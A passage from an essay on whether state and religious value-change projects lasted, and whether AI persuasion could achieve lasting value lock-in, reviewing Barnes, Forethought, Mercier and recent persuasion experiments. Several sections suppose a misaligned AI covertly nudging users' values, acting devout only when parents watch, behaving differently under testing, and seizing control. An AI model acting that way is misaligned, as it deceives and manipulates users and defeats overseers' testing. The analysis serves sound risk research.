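These answers are hard to interpret. A man who called Nazism a good idea might have been thinking of jobs and motorways rather than racial doctrine. Some respondents probably hid their sympathy from a foreign army's pollsters. If they became less afraid as the occupation went on, the rise could reflect greater honesty rather than a change of opinion. In either case, the surveys contain no sign that the first years of re-education were working on adults.

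#### What changed West German minds

West Germans nevertheless became attached to democracy. In the 1990s surveys that Pop-Eleches and Tucker used, West Germans supported it more than East Germans did. They also found that in 1998, older West Germans supported democracy more than younger ones. A 70-year-old that year had been 17 when the war ended and had spent most of his school years under the Nazis.

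Generational replacement alone would not produce that result. The young adults who looked back most fondly on Nazism in 1947 also had the longest to live, so if everyone had kept their opinions, the survivors should have been less democratic in 1998 than their children. Many must have changed their minds, or at least learned to give a different answer. This conclusion rests on a single survey, and people may grow more attached with age to whatever system they live under. The change also had limits, since people born in the 1930s were still more likely than other Germans to be committed anti-Semites.

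Prosperity could explain much of the change. Under the Weimar Republic, their first democracy, Germans lived through hyperinflation and then mass unemployment, whereas in West Germany wages rose rapidly. People who judge a political system by how well they live under it would have thought better of democracy in 1962 than in 1932. East Germans' growing distrust of democracy in the 1990s, when unemployment was high, fits this explanation.

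The timing also suggests that lessons were not the main cause, at least among people who were already adults. Re-education was most intensive in the late 1940s, when the surveys showed no progress. The timing doesn't show whether lessons affected children, because a child who started school in 1946 would not have appeared in a survey of adults until the late 1950s.

Besides teaching, the Allies banned the Nazi party, licensed new newspapers, allowed elections and, in 1949, let West Germans form their own government. These changes probably did more for democracy than the lessons did, because they gave people years of practice at it while the alternative was illegal. Researchers can't measure the two effects separately, because the same people experienced the lessons, the elections and the economic boom. Nor can they tell how democracy would have fared without any Allied support, because American,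 British and French troops stayed for decades.

### How the projects ended

Whether a value appears to survive depends partly on how the pressure behind it ended. The table compares the main projects on this point. "Sponsor" means the state or religious authority behind the project.

| Project | How it ended | What happened to the taught value |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi schooling | Military defeat, 1945 | Extreme anti-Semitism stayed more common in one generation |
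| Soviet atheism | Ruling elite abandoned it, late 1980s | Few atheists left, religion partly recovered |
| East German socialism and atheism | Ruling elite gave way to protests, 1989–90 | Irreligion and support for state welfare lasted |
| Spanish missions in Mexico | Spain lost the territory, 1821 | Catholicism lasted |
| Japan's ban on Christianity | Old rulers fell in 1868, successors lifted the ban in 1873 | Most hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church, but most Christian families had already lost their religion |
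| Conversion of the Moriscos | Sponsor expelled the converts from 1609 | Spain removed the people before anyone could find out |
| Conversion of the Saxons | Christian rule continued | Christianity lasted |
| Egypt's poll tax on non-Muslims | Government abolished it in 1856, Muslim rule continued | Islam lasted |
| Allied re-education | Allies handed over to an elected government, 1949 | Democracy lasted, with Allied support |
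| Communist China | Still running | Nobody can safely find out |

Only Soviet atheism and Japan's ban on Christianity were followed by a clear return to the old religion, and in both cases the regime that had promoted the change had lost power or was losing it. In Saxony and Egypt, where rulers of the new religion stayed in charge, few people went back. People there may have come to believe in the new religion, or going back may have remained too dangerous, as it did in Egypt, where leaving Islam carried the death penalty. These explanations are hard to tell apart while the regime that promoted the change stays in power.

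Historians can best judge whether taught values last when the regime that taught them has fallen. Some regimes fell for reasons that had little to do with whether people believed what they taught. The Nazis, for example, lost a war against stronger armies. Their schools had only twelve years to teach Nazi values, so nobody knows what a third generation of pupils would have believed.

The Soviet case is different because the people running the project lost their own conviction. By the last decades of Soviet rule, many party members had joined to advance their careers, and when the system became hard to sustain, its leaders did not defend it to the end. A project can fail in this way even if it has persuaded much of the population, because its sponsors also have to pass their values on to their successors.

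The Russian revival does not show that people always return to their old values. If the party had remained willing and able to enforce its views for another seventy years, everyone who had known Russia before Communism would have been long dead. Japan's rulers suppressed Christianity for even longer than that, and most Christian families there seem never to have returned to the faith.

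## The case that an AI could succeed where states failed

Soviet leaders stopped believing in their own project before they had finished changing everyone else's values, and the Nazis were defeated in war. Both projects may have failed only because their sponsors lacked good persuaders and reliable officials, or because somebody stopped them, so their failure doesn't show that people's values are hard to change. On this view, the historical record is weak evidence about what an AI could do, because AI would remove the limits that defeated past projects.

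The sponsor could be a misaligned AI with its own aims or a government that uses AI. Most people who developed the argument had human sponsors in mind, so parts of it don't easily apply to a misaligned AI.

### Early arguments about persuasion tools

Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of this case in *Persuasion Tools*, posted on the online forum LessWrong two years before the release of ChatGPT. He imagined chatbots that promote a government or an ideology, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise one side on how to persuade the other. He expected ideological groups to use these tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. But he thought progress would probably be slow and defences would improve too, leaving people collectively somewhat worse at working out what is true.

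In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) described three systems that would worry her. The most powerful could talk to someone who knew it might be lying and, about half the time, become the source that person trusted most for the next few days. The second was a companion that influenced a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The third was an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also took its advice on questions whose answers they couldn't check.

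She gave the first system a 15 per cent chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and each of the others a 30 per cent chance. She called these numbers "very made-up". Once AI could make such plans, she thought, the main danger would be AI seizing power, with manipulation as only one of its methods. She guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as serious a threat as the more familiar ways of losing control of AI.

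Barnes based much of her essay on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel. The two works are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

### Enough persuaders for everyone

The Soviet campaign for atheism relied on lecturers who often knew little about science or religion and who addressed whole rooms at once. Suppose a government wanted to give each of 100 million adults an hour of individual attention a week. If each agitator worked 40 hours, it would need:

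100,000,000 ÷ 40 = 2,500,000 full-time agitators.

That is more than the entire membership of the Knowledge Society, which took over the Soviet campaign after the war. Even if a government could find enough people, most of them would not be very persuasive.

Software would need computers instead of agitators. If people spread their conversations evenly over the week, about 600,000 would be under way at any moment. Forethought estimated that hardware renting for about $10 an hour could probably match the computing power of a human brain, and that the world had enough chips to run perhaps a few million such systems. Using one system for each conversation would cost about $1 billion a week. The cost would probably be far lower, because a chatbot can serve many people from the same hardware. Chatbots also already have a large audience. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people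 were using ChatGPT every week.

Barnes argues that political persuasion has seemed weak mainly because people get too little personal attention. Canvassers get a few minutes on a doorstep and change few minds, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, though she admits good data are hard to find. An AI could spend as much time with someone as a partner does, and could have far more practice at persuasion. By her calculation, a company that paid people $20 an hour to talk to its system and then report their opinions could buy 30 million ten-minute conversations for $100 million.

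This argument depends on influence continuing to build over hundreds of hours of conversation. A husband may influence his wife's politics because they share a mortgage and children, which she would not share with a chatbot. Couples also tend to choose each other partly for their views, which makes a partner's influence look greater than it is.

Training a system for lasting influence may also be harder than one would expect from the number of conversations. What a person says ten minutes after a chat is easy to record, but it may not match what she believes or how she will act next year. Barnes thought companies could partly solve this with follow-up surveys. She also pointed out that humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them, so there may be few easy tricks left to find. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into controlling minds, had little success.

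### Knowing what people privately think

The Soviet government expected its 1937 census to find few religious believers and was badly wrong. A government that cannot tell people who have adopted its values from people who are pretending has no way to know which of its lessons work, and it may go on paying for ones that don't for decades.

An AI personal assistant might learn much more than a census-taker, since people could consult it about their marriages, debts and doubts. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, authoritarian governments use such conversations to predict who will join a protest or criticise the ruling party, then run studies lasting several years to learn which tactics change the prediction. She notes that the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department has published plans to use AI for "thought management", including monitoring what individuals believe and tailoring content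 to them. These plans are weak evidence of what the state actually does, however, and a study she cites, using data from 2016, found that the Chinese state was not automating its propaganda at all.

People would have to speak to the AI as freely as if nobody were listening. Once they suspected that it reported to the police, they would have the same reasons to falsify their preferences that they had with the census-taker. A government known for surveillance might therefore learn little more from its chatbots than from its polls. A misaligned AI would have an advantage as long as nobody suspected it, because users would see no reason to hide anything from it.

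### Inside the household

Many families kept a forbidden religion alive because officials could not follow the children home. An AI tutor or companion would already be in the home. It could weaken parents' influence without frightening them into silence, by taking up some of the time they would otherwise have spent teaching their children.

The effect could be large over two generations. If nobody outside the family teaches a value and parents pass it on nine times out of ten, 81 per cent of their grandchildren will hold it. If a tutor cuts the parents' success rate to six in ten, only 36 per cent will.

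Barnes imagined that AI tutors would spread because they raised test scores, and that teachers would first adopt them to supplement ordinary lessons. But she saw that parents might choose tutors that agreed with them. Even in 2016, about 40 per cent of Americans said they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. Parents who feel that strongly could use AI to pass on their own values more effectively, which would make the household a stronger refuge from outside influence.

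AI would therefore weaken parents' ability to pass on their values only if they could not choose the tutor, or if the tutor they chose secretly taught something else. A government could remove the choice by licensing only one product. Secret teaching is the particular danger of a misaligned AI, since a family might pay for a devout tutor and get one that seemed devout only when a parent was in the room. In the scenario Barnes thought most likely, after ten years AI tutors in authoritarian countries were not much better at indoctrination than the existing teachers and curriculum.

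### Officials who do not defect

Forethought points out that many coups and revolutions succeed only because some of the state's own supporters, such as soldiers or police, join in or stand aside. A regime that automated its essential work with loyal AI systems would have no such supporters to lose.

Forethought also considers how such a regime could control everyone else. In the extreme case, the regime could assign one AI to watch each person. Forethought expects AI systems eventually to outnumber humans by so much that this would take up only a small part of the economy. The regime could check the AIs doing the watching by placing copies in simulated crises and examining their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

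The regime would first have to know how to build AI that reliably shares its aims, which nobody yet does. Forethought thinks a dominant regime would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. Its systems would only need to be about as capable as humans, and it could spend years testing them because it would have no competitors to keep up with.

A misaligned AI exists because its makers failed to give it the values they intended, and it might fail in the same way when it built successors. It could avoid part of this problem by running exact copies of itself, but copies with different experiences could still come into conflict. Forethought expects misaligned AI to take control if people deploy advanced AI without solving the alignment problem, but does not discuss whether that AI could then build a stable institution.

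### A sponsor whose aims stay fixed

Forethought's most ambitious argument is about the sponsor's own values. The essay cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that handing power to new leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four more years if he had not aged, so succession may matter less than Caplan thought.

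Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could stop this kind of drift almost entirely, in three steps:

1. An institution records its values in far more detail than a constitution can, by storing whole artificial minds that can judge new cases. Many copies in different places protect the record from accidents, and digital error correction protects it from gradual corruption.
2. The institution uses AI systems to pursue those values. Because learning about the world might change a system's aims, it regularly resets systems to an earlier state. For important decisions, it starts up fresh copies of the original mind, briefs them in different ways and lets them vote.
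3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.

Voting works well against random errors. Suppose each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted, independently of the others. The chance that at least two have drifted is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent.

It gives no protection if the same argument would change every copy's mind. Forethought answers that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, and in the extreme could halt philosophy and technology altogether. Forethought claims only that this is feasible, and says little about how likely anyone is to do it.

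The argument is about the institution's values, which its population might never come to share. But a sponsor that never tired could maintain the pressure for as long as Egypt's rulers kept their poll tax, until nobody remembered the old ways. The AI's aims would have to be clear enough to preserve, but a misaligned system might have a muddled set of aims that changed as it learned.

### Rivals who could end the project

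Defeating its sponsor has been the surest way to end a project to remake people's values. Rivals can also weaken such a project just by existing. Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Forethought replies that neither threat would apply under a world government, or under an institution too dominant for anyone to challenge.

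That condition is very hard to meet. Several companies and governments are building advanced AI, and until one of them is far ahead, any persuasive system will have to compete with others. A system that promotes a strange goal may lose to rivals that promote things people already like.

A dominant AI might also have little reason to remake people's values. Forethought notes that authoritarian governments restrict ideas because those ideas might win over their supporters. If reliable AI systems did all the essential work, the rest of the population could think what they liked without threatening the regime. An AI would then have reason to convert people mainly if it needed their consent to become dominant, or if its goal was to change what they want.

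### What a ruler would do with cheap persuasion

If persuasion became cheap, rulers might not use it to make everyone agree with them. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that can pay to shift public opinion. Each further point costs more than the last, and opinion stays where it is until someone pays to move it again. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite prefers. That policy needs the support of half the public to pass, and the elite gets a fixed reward if it does.

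In this model, a single elite never tries to build a consensus. It either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because it may want the opposite policy next year and a divided public is easy to swing either way. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". As persuasion gets easier, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

The result changes when two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public would be easy for the rival to win back, so the elite in power may push opinion into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, where the majority is just large enough that the rival would not find it worthwhile to overturn it.

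How large a majority is safe depends on the cost of persuasion. Suppose, as an illustration, that the reward is 1 and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs *k* × *x*². The rival will pay for a shift only if it is smaller than:

√(1 ÷ *k*).

If *k* is 25, that limit is 20 percentage points, so a majority of 70 per cent is safe until the leader's next turn. If *k* falls to 9, the leader needs a majority of 83 per cent to be safe, and if *k* is below 4, even a unanimous public is not safe. Similarly, in Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, society can settle into a lasting consensus when persuasion is expensive, but when it is very cheap, neither elite can deter the other and opinion moves to an even split.

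At least in this model, value lock-in would therefore be harder if rivals could also persuade people easily. Easy persuasion makes lock-in more plausible only when one side has a monopoly on it.

Kunievsky models human elites and assumes, without measuring it, that AI makes persuasion easier. His model also leaves out parents who counter the elite's persuasion at home and people's tendency to react against pressure. Unlike his single elite, a misaligned AI with one fixed goal would not need to keep public opinion easy to reverse. But if it only needed permission for a policy, it could stop once it had a bare majority and leave everyone else's values alone.

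### Governments that set an AI's values openly

Some governments already tell AI services what values to express. In 2017 two Chinese chatbots, XiaoBing and BabyQ, went offline for modification after making negative remarks about the Communist Party, as Barnes recounts. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required providers serving the public to uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

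These rules determine what an AI says, but users may not believe it. A student who has sat through compulsory political education may treat an official chatbot as one more lesson. The rules are also public, so people who dislike the values know whom to blame. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, a government creates an AI celebrity who praises the ruling party, and the public laughs at it.

### Influence that nobody notices

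Backlash usually needs a visible oppressor. German-American parents in Ohio knew that the state had banned German lessons, and the Moriscos knew who had outlawed their clothes. If people don't notice an attempt to change their values, they have nothing to organise against and no reason to teach their children more at home.

A misaligned AI's biggest advantage over a state may be that it could influence people without their noticing. A ruler normally wants people to know who is in charge, but an AI whose only goal was the result could act through advice people had asked for. In Barnes's central scenario, even governments learn to work this way, using chatbots that mostly avoid controversial subjects, nudge people on minor ones and filter what they read.

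Suppose a woman asks her assistant how to fix her boiler, how to fill in her tax return and whether to move closer to her ageing mother. The boiler works and the tax office accepts the return, so she has good reason to trust the assistant. On the third question, it gives slightly more weight to her career than it would have a year earlier, and she has no way to check that answer. If millions of people get the same slight push for thirty years, they may come to care less about living near their parents and believe they reached that view themselves. Nobody would be pretending to agree, so there would be no hidden opposition that could emerge later.

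The push would have to be too small for anyone to detect but large enough to change a society, and that is difficult when so many people receive it. Suppose the assistant used to recommend moving closer in 50 per cent of such cases and now does so in 48 per cent. One user would never notice, but a researcher who asked the old and new versions the question 20,000 times each would expect chance alone to make the two rates differ by only about half a percentage point, so a two-point change would stand out.

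That test works only if the researcher thinks to ask the question and has an untainted version for comparison. The AI must also behave the same way during tests as in normal use. Forethought warns that a system might behave badly only in situations its testers could not reproduce, such as a conversation that has gone on for years. An AI adviser that someone has used since childhood would be in that situation.

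## The case that better targeting would not be enough

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people are hard to influence, and that most propagandists have failed for that reason. People who fear a persuasive AI assume instead that people are fairly easy to influence once someone finds the right words for each of them. If Mercier is right, users would still doubt an AI that had complete information about them, as audiences doubted the Soviet Union's lecturers on atheism.

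### How people judge what they are told

In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) argues from evolution that well-adapted humans should be wary of harmful messages. In an early 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he explained that if our ancestors had usually lost out by believing what they heard, they would have evolved to stop listening. But humans rely on other people's word for almost everything, so in his view they must be reasonably good at telling reliable messages from unreliable ones.

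According to Mercier, people first compare a claim with what they already believe. A woman who is told that there is an elephant in her garden will probably dismiss the claim. She may still accept it if the speaker has a good argument or if she trusts him. Her trust depends on whether he is likely to know and whether he has a reason to mislead her. A man might take his brother's word on most things but ignore his advice to fold when they are playing poker against each other.

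These checks make people slow to change their minds. In experiments on questions such as the length of the Nile, people who learn someone else's guess move their own about a third of the way towards it. Mercier also accepts evidence that tired or distracted people tend to keep their views, which would make exhaustion a poor method of conversion.

Mercier says, though, that people check claims most carefully when a mistake would harm them, and less carefully when a belief hardly affects what they do. An employee who has seen his boss shredding documents will usually keep quiet because he is frightened. People who believe that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks, however, say so in public and don't seem to expect the CIA to retaliate.

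This is a problem for the sceptical case, because states and churches have often tried to change beliefs of the second kind. A Saxon farmer's beliefs about the Trinity did not affect his harvest. By Mercier's own account, people should be least vigilant about accepting such beliefs. But a belief that people accept so easily may also do little to change how they live, in which case the persuader has not achieved internalisation.

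### Propaganda and the Nazi case

A poster or a broadcast gives people little reason to change their minds. They don't know the speaker, they suspect he wants something, and he has no time to answer their objections. Mercier therefore expects them to accept mainly what fits their existing views, and he thinks the history of advertising, propaganda and missionary work supports this. He also cites the failure to convert American prisoners in the Korean War, though he underestimated how many refused to go home.

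Nazi Germany is the obvious objection. *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022), Darwinian Business' review of Mercier's 2020 book, reports his answer that little persuasion took place and that the audience's state of mind mattered more than the demagogue. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that during the war the regime could no longer get Germans to believe its propaganda, so it tried to discredit the BBC instead. *Audiences of Nazism*, a book on how Germans received the regime's media, points out that readers had to interpret what they read and that many later remembered looking for hints between the lines, though some of those memories may flatter the people who reported them.

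Hitler thought that force was not enough and that he had to win people over, according to The Daily Beast's *How the Nazis Sold the Third Reich* (2016), an extract from a book on Nazi propaganda. That explains why he put so much effort into propaganda, but it doesn't show whether the propaganda worked.

The German studies support Mercier on radio, since anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of hostility to Jews. They support him less on schools, because pupils seem to have become more anti-Semitic even in places without that history. Mercier's account is more convincing for adults than for young children, who have few beliefs of their own to compare with their teacher's and have found the teacher right about other things, such as spelling.

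Even careful adults make mistakes. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that other writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare.

### Attention

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier applied Mercier's view to AI. They argued that the internet already holds far more misleading material than anyone wants to read, and that although AI makes such material cheaper to write, the main difficulty is getting people to look at it. They calculated that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news before misinformation overtook reliable news.

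Personal tailoring also has a drawback. Mercier points out that people like to discuss what they have read, and that much persuasion happens second-hand. An argument that persuades only one reader is not much use when she tries it on her friends.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the subject after the elections of 2024, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. They found that AI deception had not had the effects people feared, and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered more. They also answer the objection that propaganda works by repetition. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, about three a day, and barely affected them. In other studies, repeating a claim made people more likely to believe it only when they trusted the source.

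Those voters were adults in a contested election, so the result is weak evidence about how a child would respond to hearing one side for ten years. The AI systems available during the 2024 elections were also much weaker than today's.

The argument from attention has held up worst, because an assistant that people already use for other things has their attention. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a report on experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues at Yale, still names the difficulty of getting people to talk to political chatbots as a major limit on their influence. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier left out chatbots that form relationships with people, calling the possibility "entirely speculative". In their calculation about misinformation, they also assumed that reliable and misleading material compete for readers, but a single assistant can supply both.

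### Trust and rivals

Mercier thinks people judge news mainly by who vouches for it. When Queen Elizabeth II died, almost everyone believed the news at once because they trusted journalists on such matters. Journalists had earned that trust over many years by usually being right, and a newspaper that invented a royal death would lose much of it in a day. An AI company could lose trust in the same way if someone caught its assistant slanting answers.

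Distrust may protect people less than this suggests. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Warning participants about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, whereas correcting the article's claims did. An assistant that tilts its advice only slightly, though, may make no false claims to correct.

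Rivals make exposure more likely. Mercier notes that a town's only newspaper can get away with errors that a competitor would point out. Other AI systems could point out an assistant's errors, and journalists could use them to check its answers. People also hear counterarguments from their families and friends. Mercier thinks family and friends were a large part of why individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, a change that happened over decades of argument among people who knew each other.

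All this holds only if nobody can silence the rivals. Mercier thinks the Russian government has done less to persuade Russians to support the invasion of Ukraine than to stop foreign media from changing their minds. He says one official channel is enough for people who take little interest in the news. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and Simon and Altay also confine themselves to broadly democratic countries. Their case is therefore weakest for the governments most likely to try to remake people's values.

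### Values that rest on daily life

Someone can also change what people believe without changing what they want. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Raising the price of cigarettes reduces smoking much more than telling people to quit. Voters follow their party's lead on many issues, but stop when the party's position goes too strongly against their own interests.

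The historical cases offer some support for this. East Germans who had opposed the Communist party still came to expect the state to provide for them, probably because it had done so for forty years. Mercier makes a similar point about religious converts. Sociologists have found that people usually join a group because they like its company or need its help, and adopt its doctrines later.

On this view, an AI could praise large families every day and still have little effect on a couple who can't afford a second bedroom. But a companion chatbot does offer company, which is one of the things that draw people into religious groups. If belief tends to follow belonging, a lonely man might adopt his chatbot's outlook without hearing a good argument for it.

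### Whether poor targeting was ever the obstacle

The organisers of the most successful projects knew very little about the individuals they were trying to change. East German officials needed to know whether a 14-year-old had gone through the *Jugendweihe* ceremony, which was much the same for every child. Egypt's tax collectors needed to know a man's religion and roughly what he earned. Nazi teachers taught racial doctrine to whole classes at once.

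Chinese thought reform was far better targeted, since cellmates tailored their criticism to each prisoner, yet it made hardly any lasting converts among Western prisoners. Although these prisoners were unusually hard to convert, their case shows that imprisoning someone and knowing a great deal about him may not be enough to change his values for good.

Better targeting would not have removed the main obstacle in some of the failures. A sermon tailored to a particular Morisco would still have left many professions closed to him because of his ancestors. Indonesia's government lost pupils to Islamic schools, and it would have faced that competition even if its teachers had known each child well.

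This weakens the claim that AI would succeed because it can target people, but it doesn't show that targeting is useless. Governments that controlled schools and careers could do without targeting, but a sponsor without that control might use it as a substitute. No past government had tools good enough to test whether that works.

The argument is also not reassuring if an AI gains the kind of control that East German officials had. Suppose one system marks schoolwork, sorts job applications and allocates flats across a country. It could favour families who gave up their religion, and it would need no more information about them than those officials had. The defences Mercier describes would be little help, because a couple who stop taking their children to church to get a flat have not believed anything false. Their children may then grow up without a religion.

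Such a system would have trouble keeping its purpose secret, because a penalty changes behaviour only if people know, or can guess, what it is for. If software secretly marked down churchgoers' job applications, churchgoers would become poorer but would have no reason to stay away from church. If parents learned that baptised children rarely got into university, they would have a reason to stop baptising their children, but also a reason to protest. An AI could change lessons more quietly, since pupils can absorb them without knowing who chose them. In either case, governments and employers would first have to hand over these decisions, and they might do so to save money, without any persuasion.

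### Advice that people ask for

Mercier accepts that conversation can change minds. In one experiment, canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps about transgender rights for about 20 minutes, which had a small but measurable effect on their attitudes. He also thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. But Mercier could not see how anyone would hold these conversations on a large enough scale. Language models can hold millions at once, though he said he did not know much about them.

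People may also misjudge an AI if they rely on the signs they use to judge a human speaker. It takes a person some effort to be patient, well informed and helpful, so those qualities are at least weak evidence that the person knows the subject and means well. An AI can easily show all of them, whatever its aims. People also know that a friend who lies risks losing the friendship, but they can't easily tell what an AI assistant, or the company behind it, stands to gain from misleading them.

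Another danger comes from a weakness that Mercier himself identifies: people often fail to notice that several opinions have the same origin. Suppose five friends each work out the answer to a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they all agree, and there was no reason to favour either answer beforehand, the chance that they are right is:

0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88, or 88 per cent.

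If all five friends repeated what the same assistant told them, the chance would still be only 60 per cent. Someone who asked them for a second opinion would feel much surer than she should.

The sceptics' best reply is that people who choose to consult an assistant can ignore it or switch to another. They also seem to keep some judgement of their own, as *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) concludes. If an assistant told a devout woman to stop praying, the advice would clash with nearly everything she believed, and she would probably reject it even if the assistant had been right about her boiler and tax returns.

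But an assistant need not suggest anything so implausible. She compares each suggestion with what she believes now, and that can shift a little at a time. Suppose her views lie on a scale from 0 to 100. She dismisses any suggestion more than 5 points from her current position, and moves a third of the way towards any other, as people do with guesses about the Nile. Thirty suggestions, each exactly 5 points further on, would then move her by:

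30 × 5 × ⅓ = 50 points.

Here targeting would matter a lot, because the assistant would have to know her current views in each conversation. Adding up the small shifts also assumes that nothing reverses them between conversations. If her mother rings every Sunday and her friends still go to church, they may undo most of each shift before the next one. A child who has talked to the assistant more than to anyone else would have fewer people to undo the shifts.

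## What experiments show about AI persuasion, targeting and duration

An AI assistant that nudges someone's views for years will change them greatly only if each nudge lasts long enough for the next to build on it. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much AI can change people's opinions, whether personal information about them makes it more persuasive, and how much of the change remains weeks or months later. In most of the experiments, people talked to an AI about a single issue for about ten minutes.

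### Whether it helps to know the person

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested targeting on 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

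In some conversations the researchers gave the model information about the person. The simplest version supplied the person's first rating and written reasons for it. More elaborate versions also used nine facts, such as age and party, to train the model or to pick its most promising replies. On average, personalisation added less than half a point, and no version added more than one. Other changes mattered more:

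| Change to the AI | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking replies with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models only) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

A smaller experiment seemed to show that personal information makes AI much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent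 were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information either, the odds were 22 per cent higher than against a human, a difference that could have been chance.

But the 81 per cent figure compares an AI with people. The effect of the profile itself is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it, and the original article called that difference statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The profile raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 128 per cent. An increase of 49 per cent means that, whenever one version did better than the other, it would be the one with the profile in:

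1.49 ÷ (1 + 1.49) = 0.60, or 60 per cent of cases.

The plausible range runs from 49 to 69 per cent. The experiment had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, so it can't rule out a benefit as small as the one in the British study, and the two results may be consistent.

If profiles did help GPT-4 more than the models in the British study, the format could be the reason. GPT-4 had one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose its points well, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile helped it do so. The models in the British study had several turns and could learn a person's objections from her replies, so a profile may have added little.

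Both experiments suggest that knowing a few personal facts is not the key to changing someone's mind. They provide much less evidence about an assistant that has listened to a person's worries for ten years, because no participant had that kind of history with the AI.

### Debaters and fundraisers

AI is already better than skilled people at changing opinions by text. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to a human or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

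The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

Coaching didn't make the debaters as persuasive as the AI. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they became only one point more persuasive, which could have been chance. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Normally it answered in under a second, with nearly 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the restrictions.

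Persuasion depended more on how many claims the persuader made than on how many were accurate. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to think the persuader had made things up. This is some evidence against Mercier's view that people are good at telling reliable messages from unreliable ones, at least when a stranger sends them 37 claims in 15 minutes.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and AI raised about 21p more.

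The contest suited the AI in some ways. Canvassers usually work face to face, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared answers. More importantly for the historical comparison, the human persuaders were all strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. An AI that can out-argue a debating champion on tax policy may still be less persuasive than the listener's own parent.

### How much is left months later

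The best-known evidence that AI can change beliefs lastingly comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought facts could barely change people's belief in these theories because believing them meets emotional needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the reasons each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in other conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed also fell.

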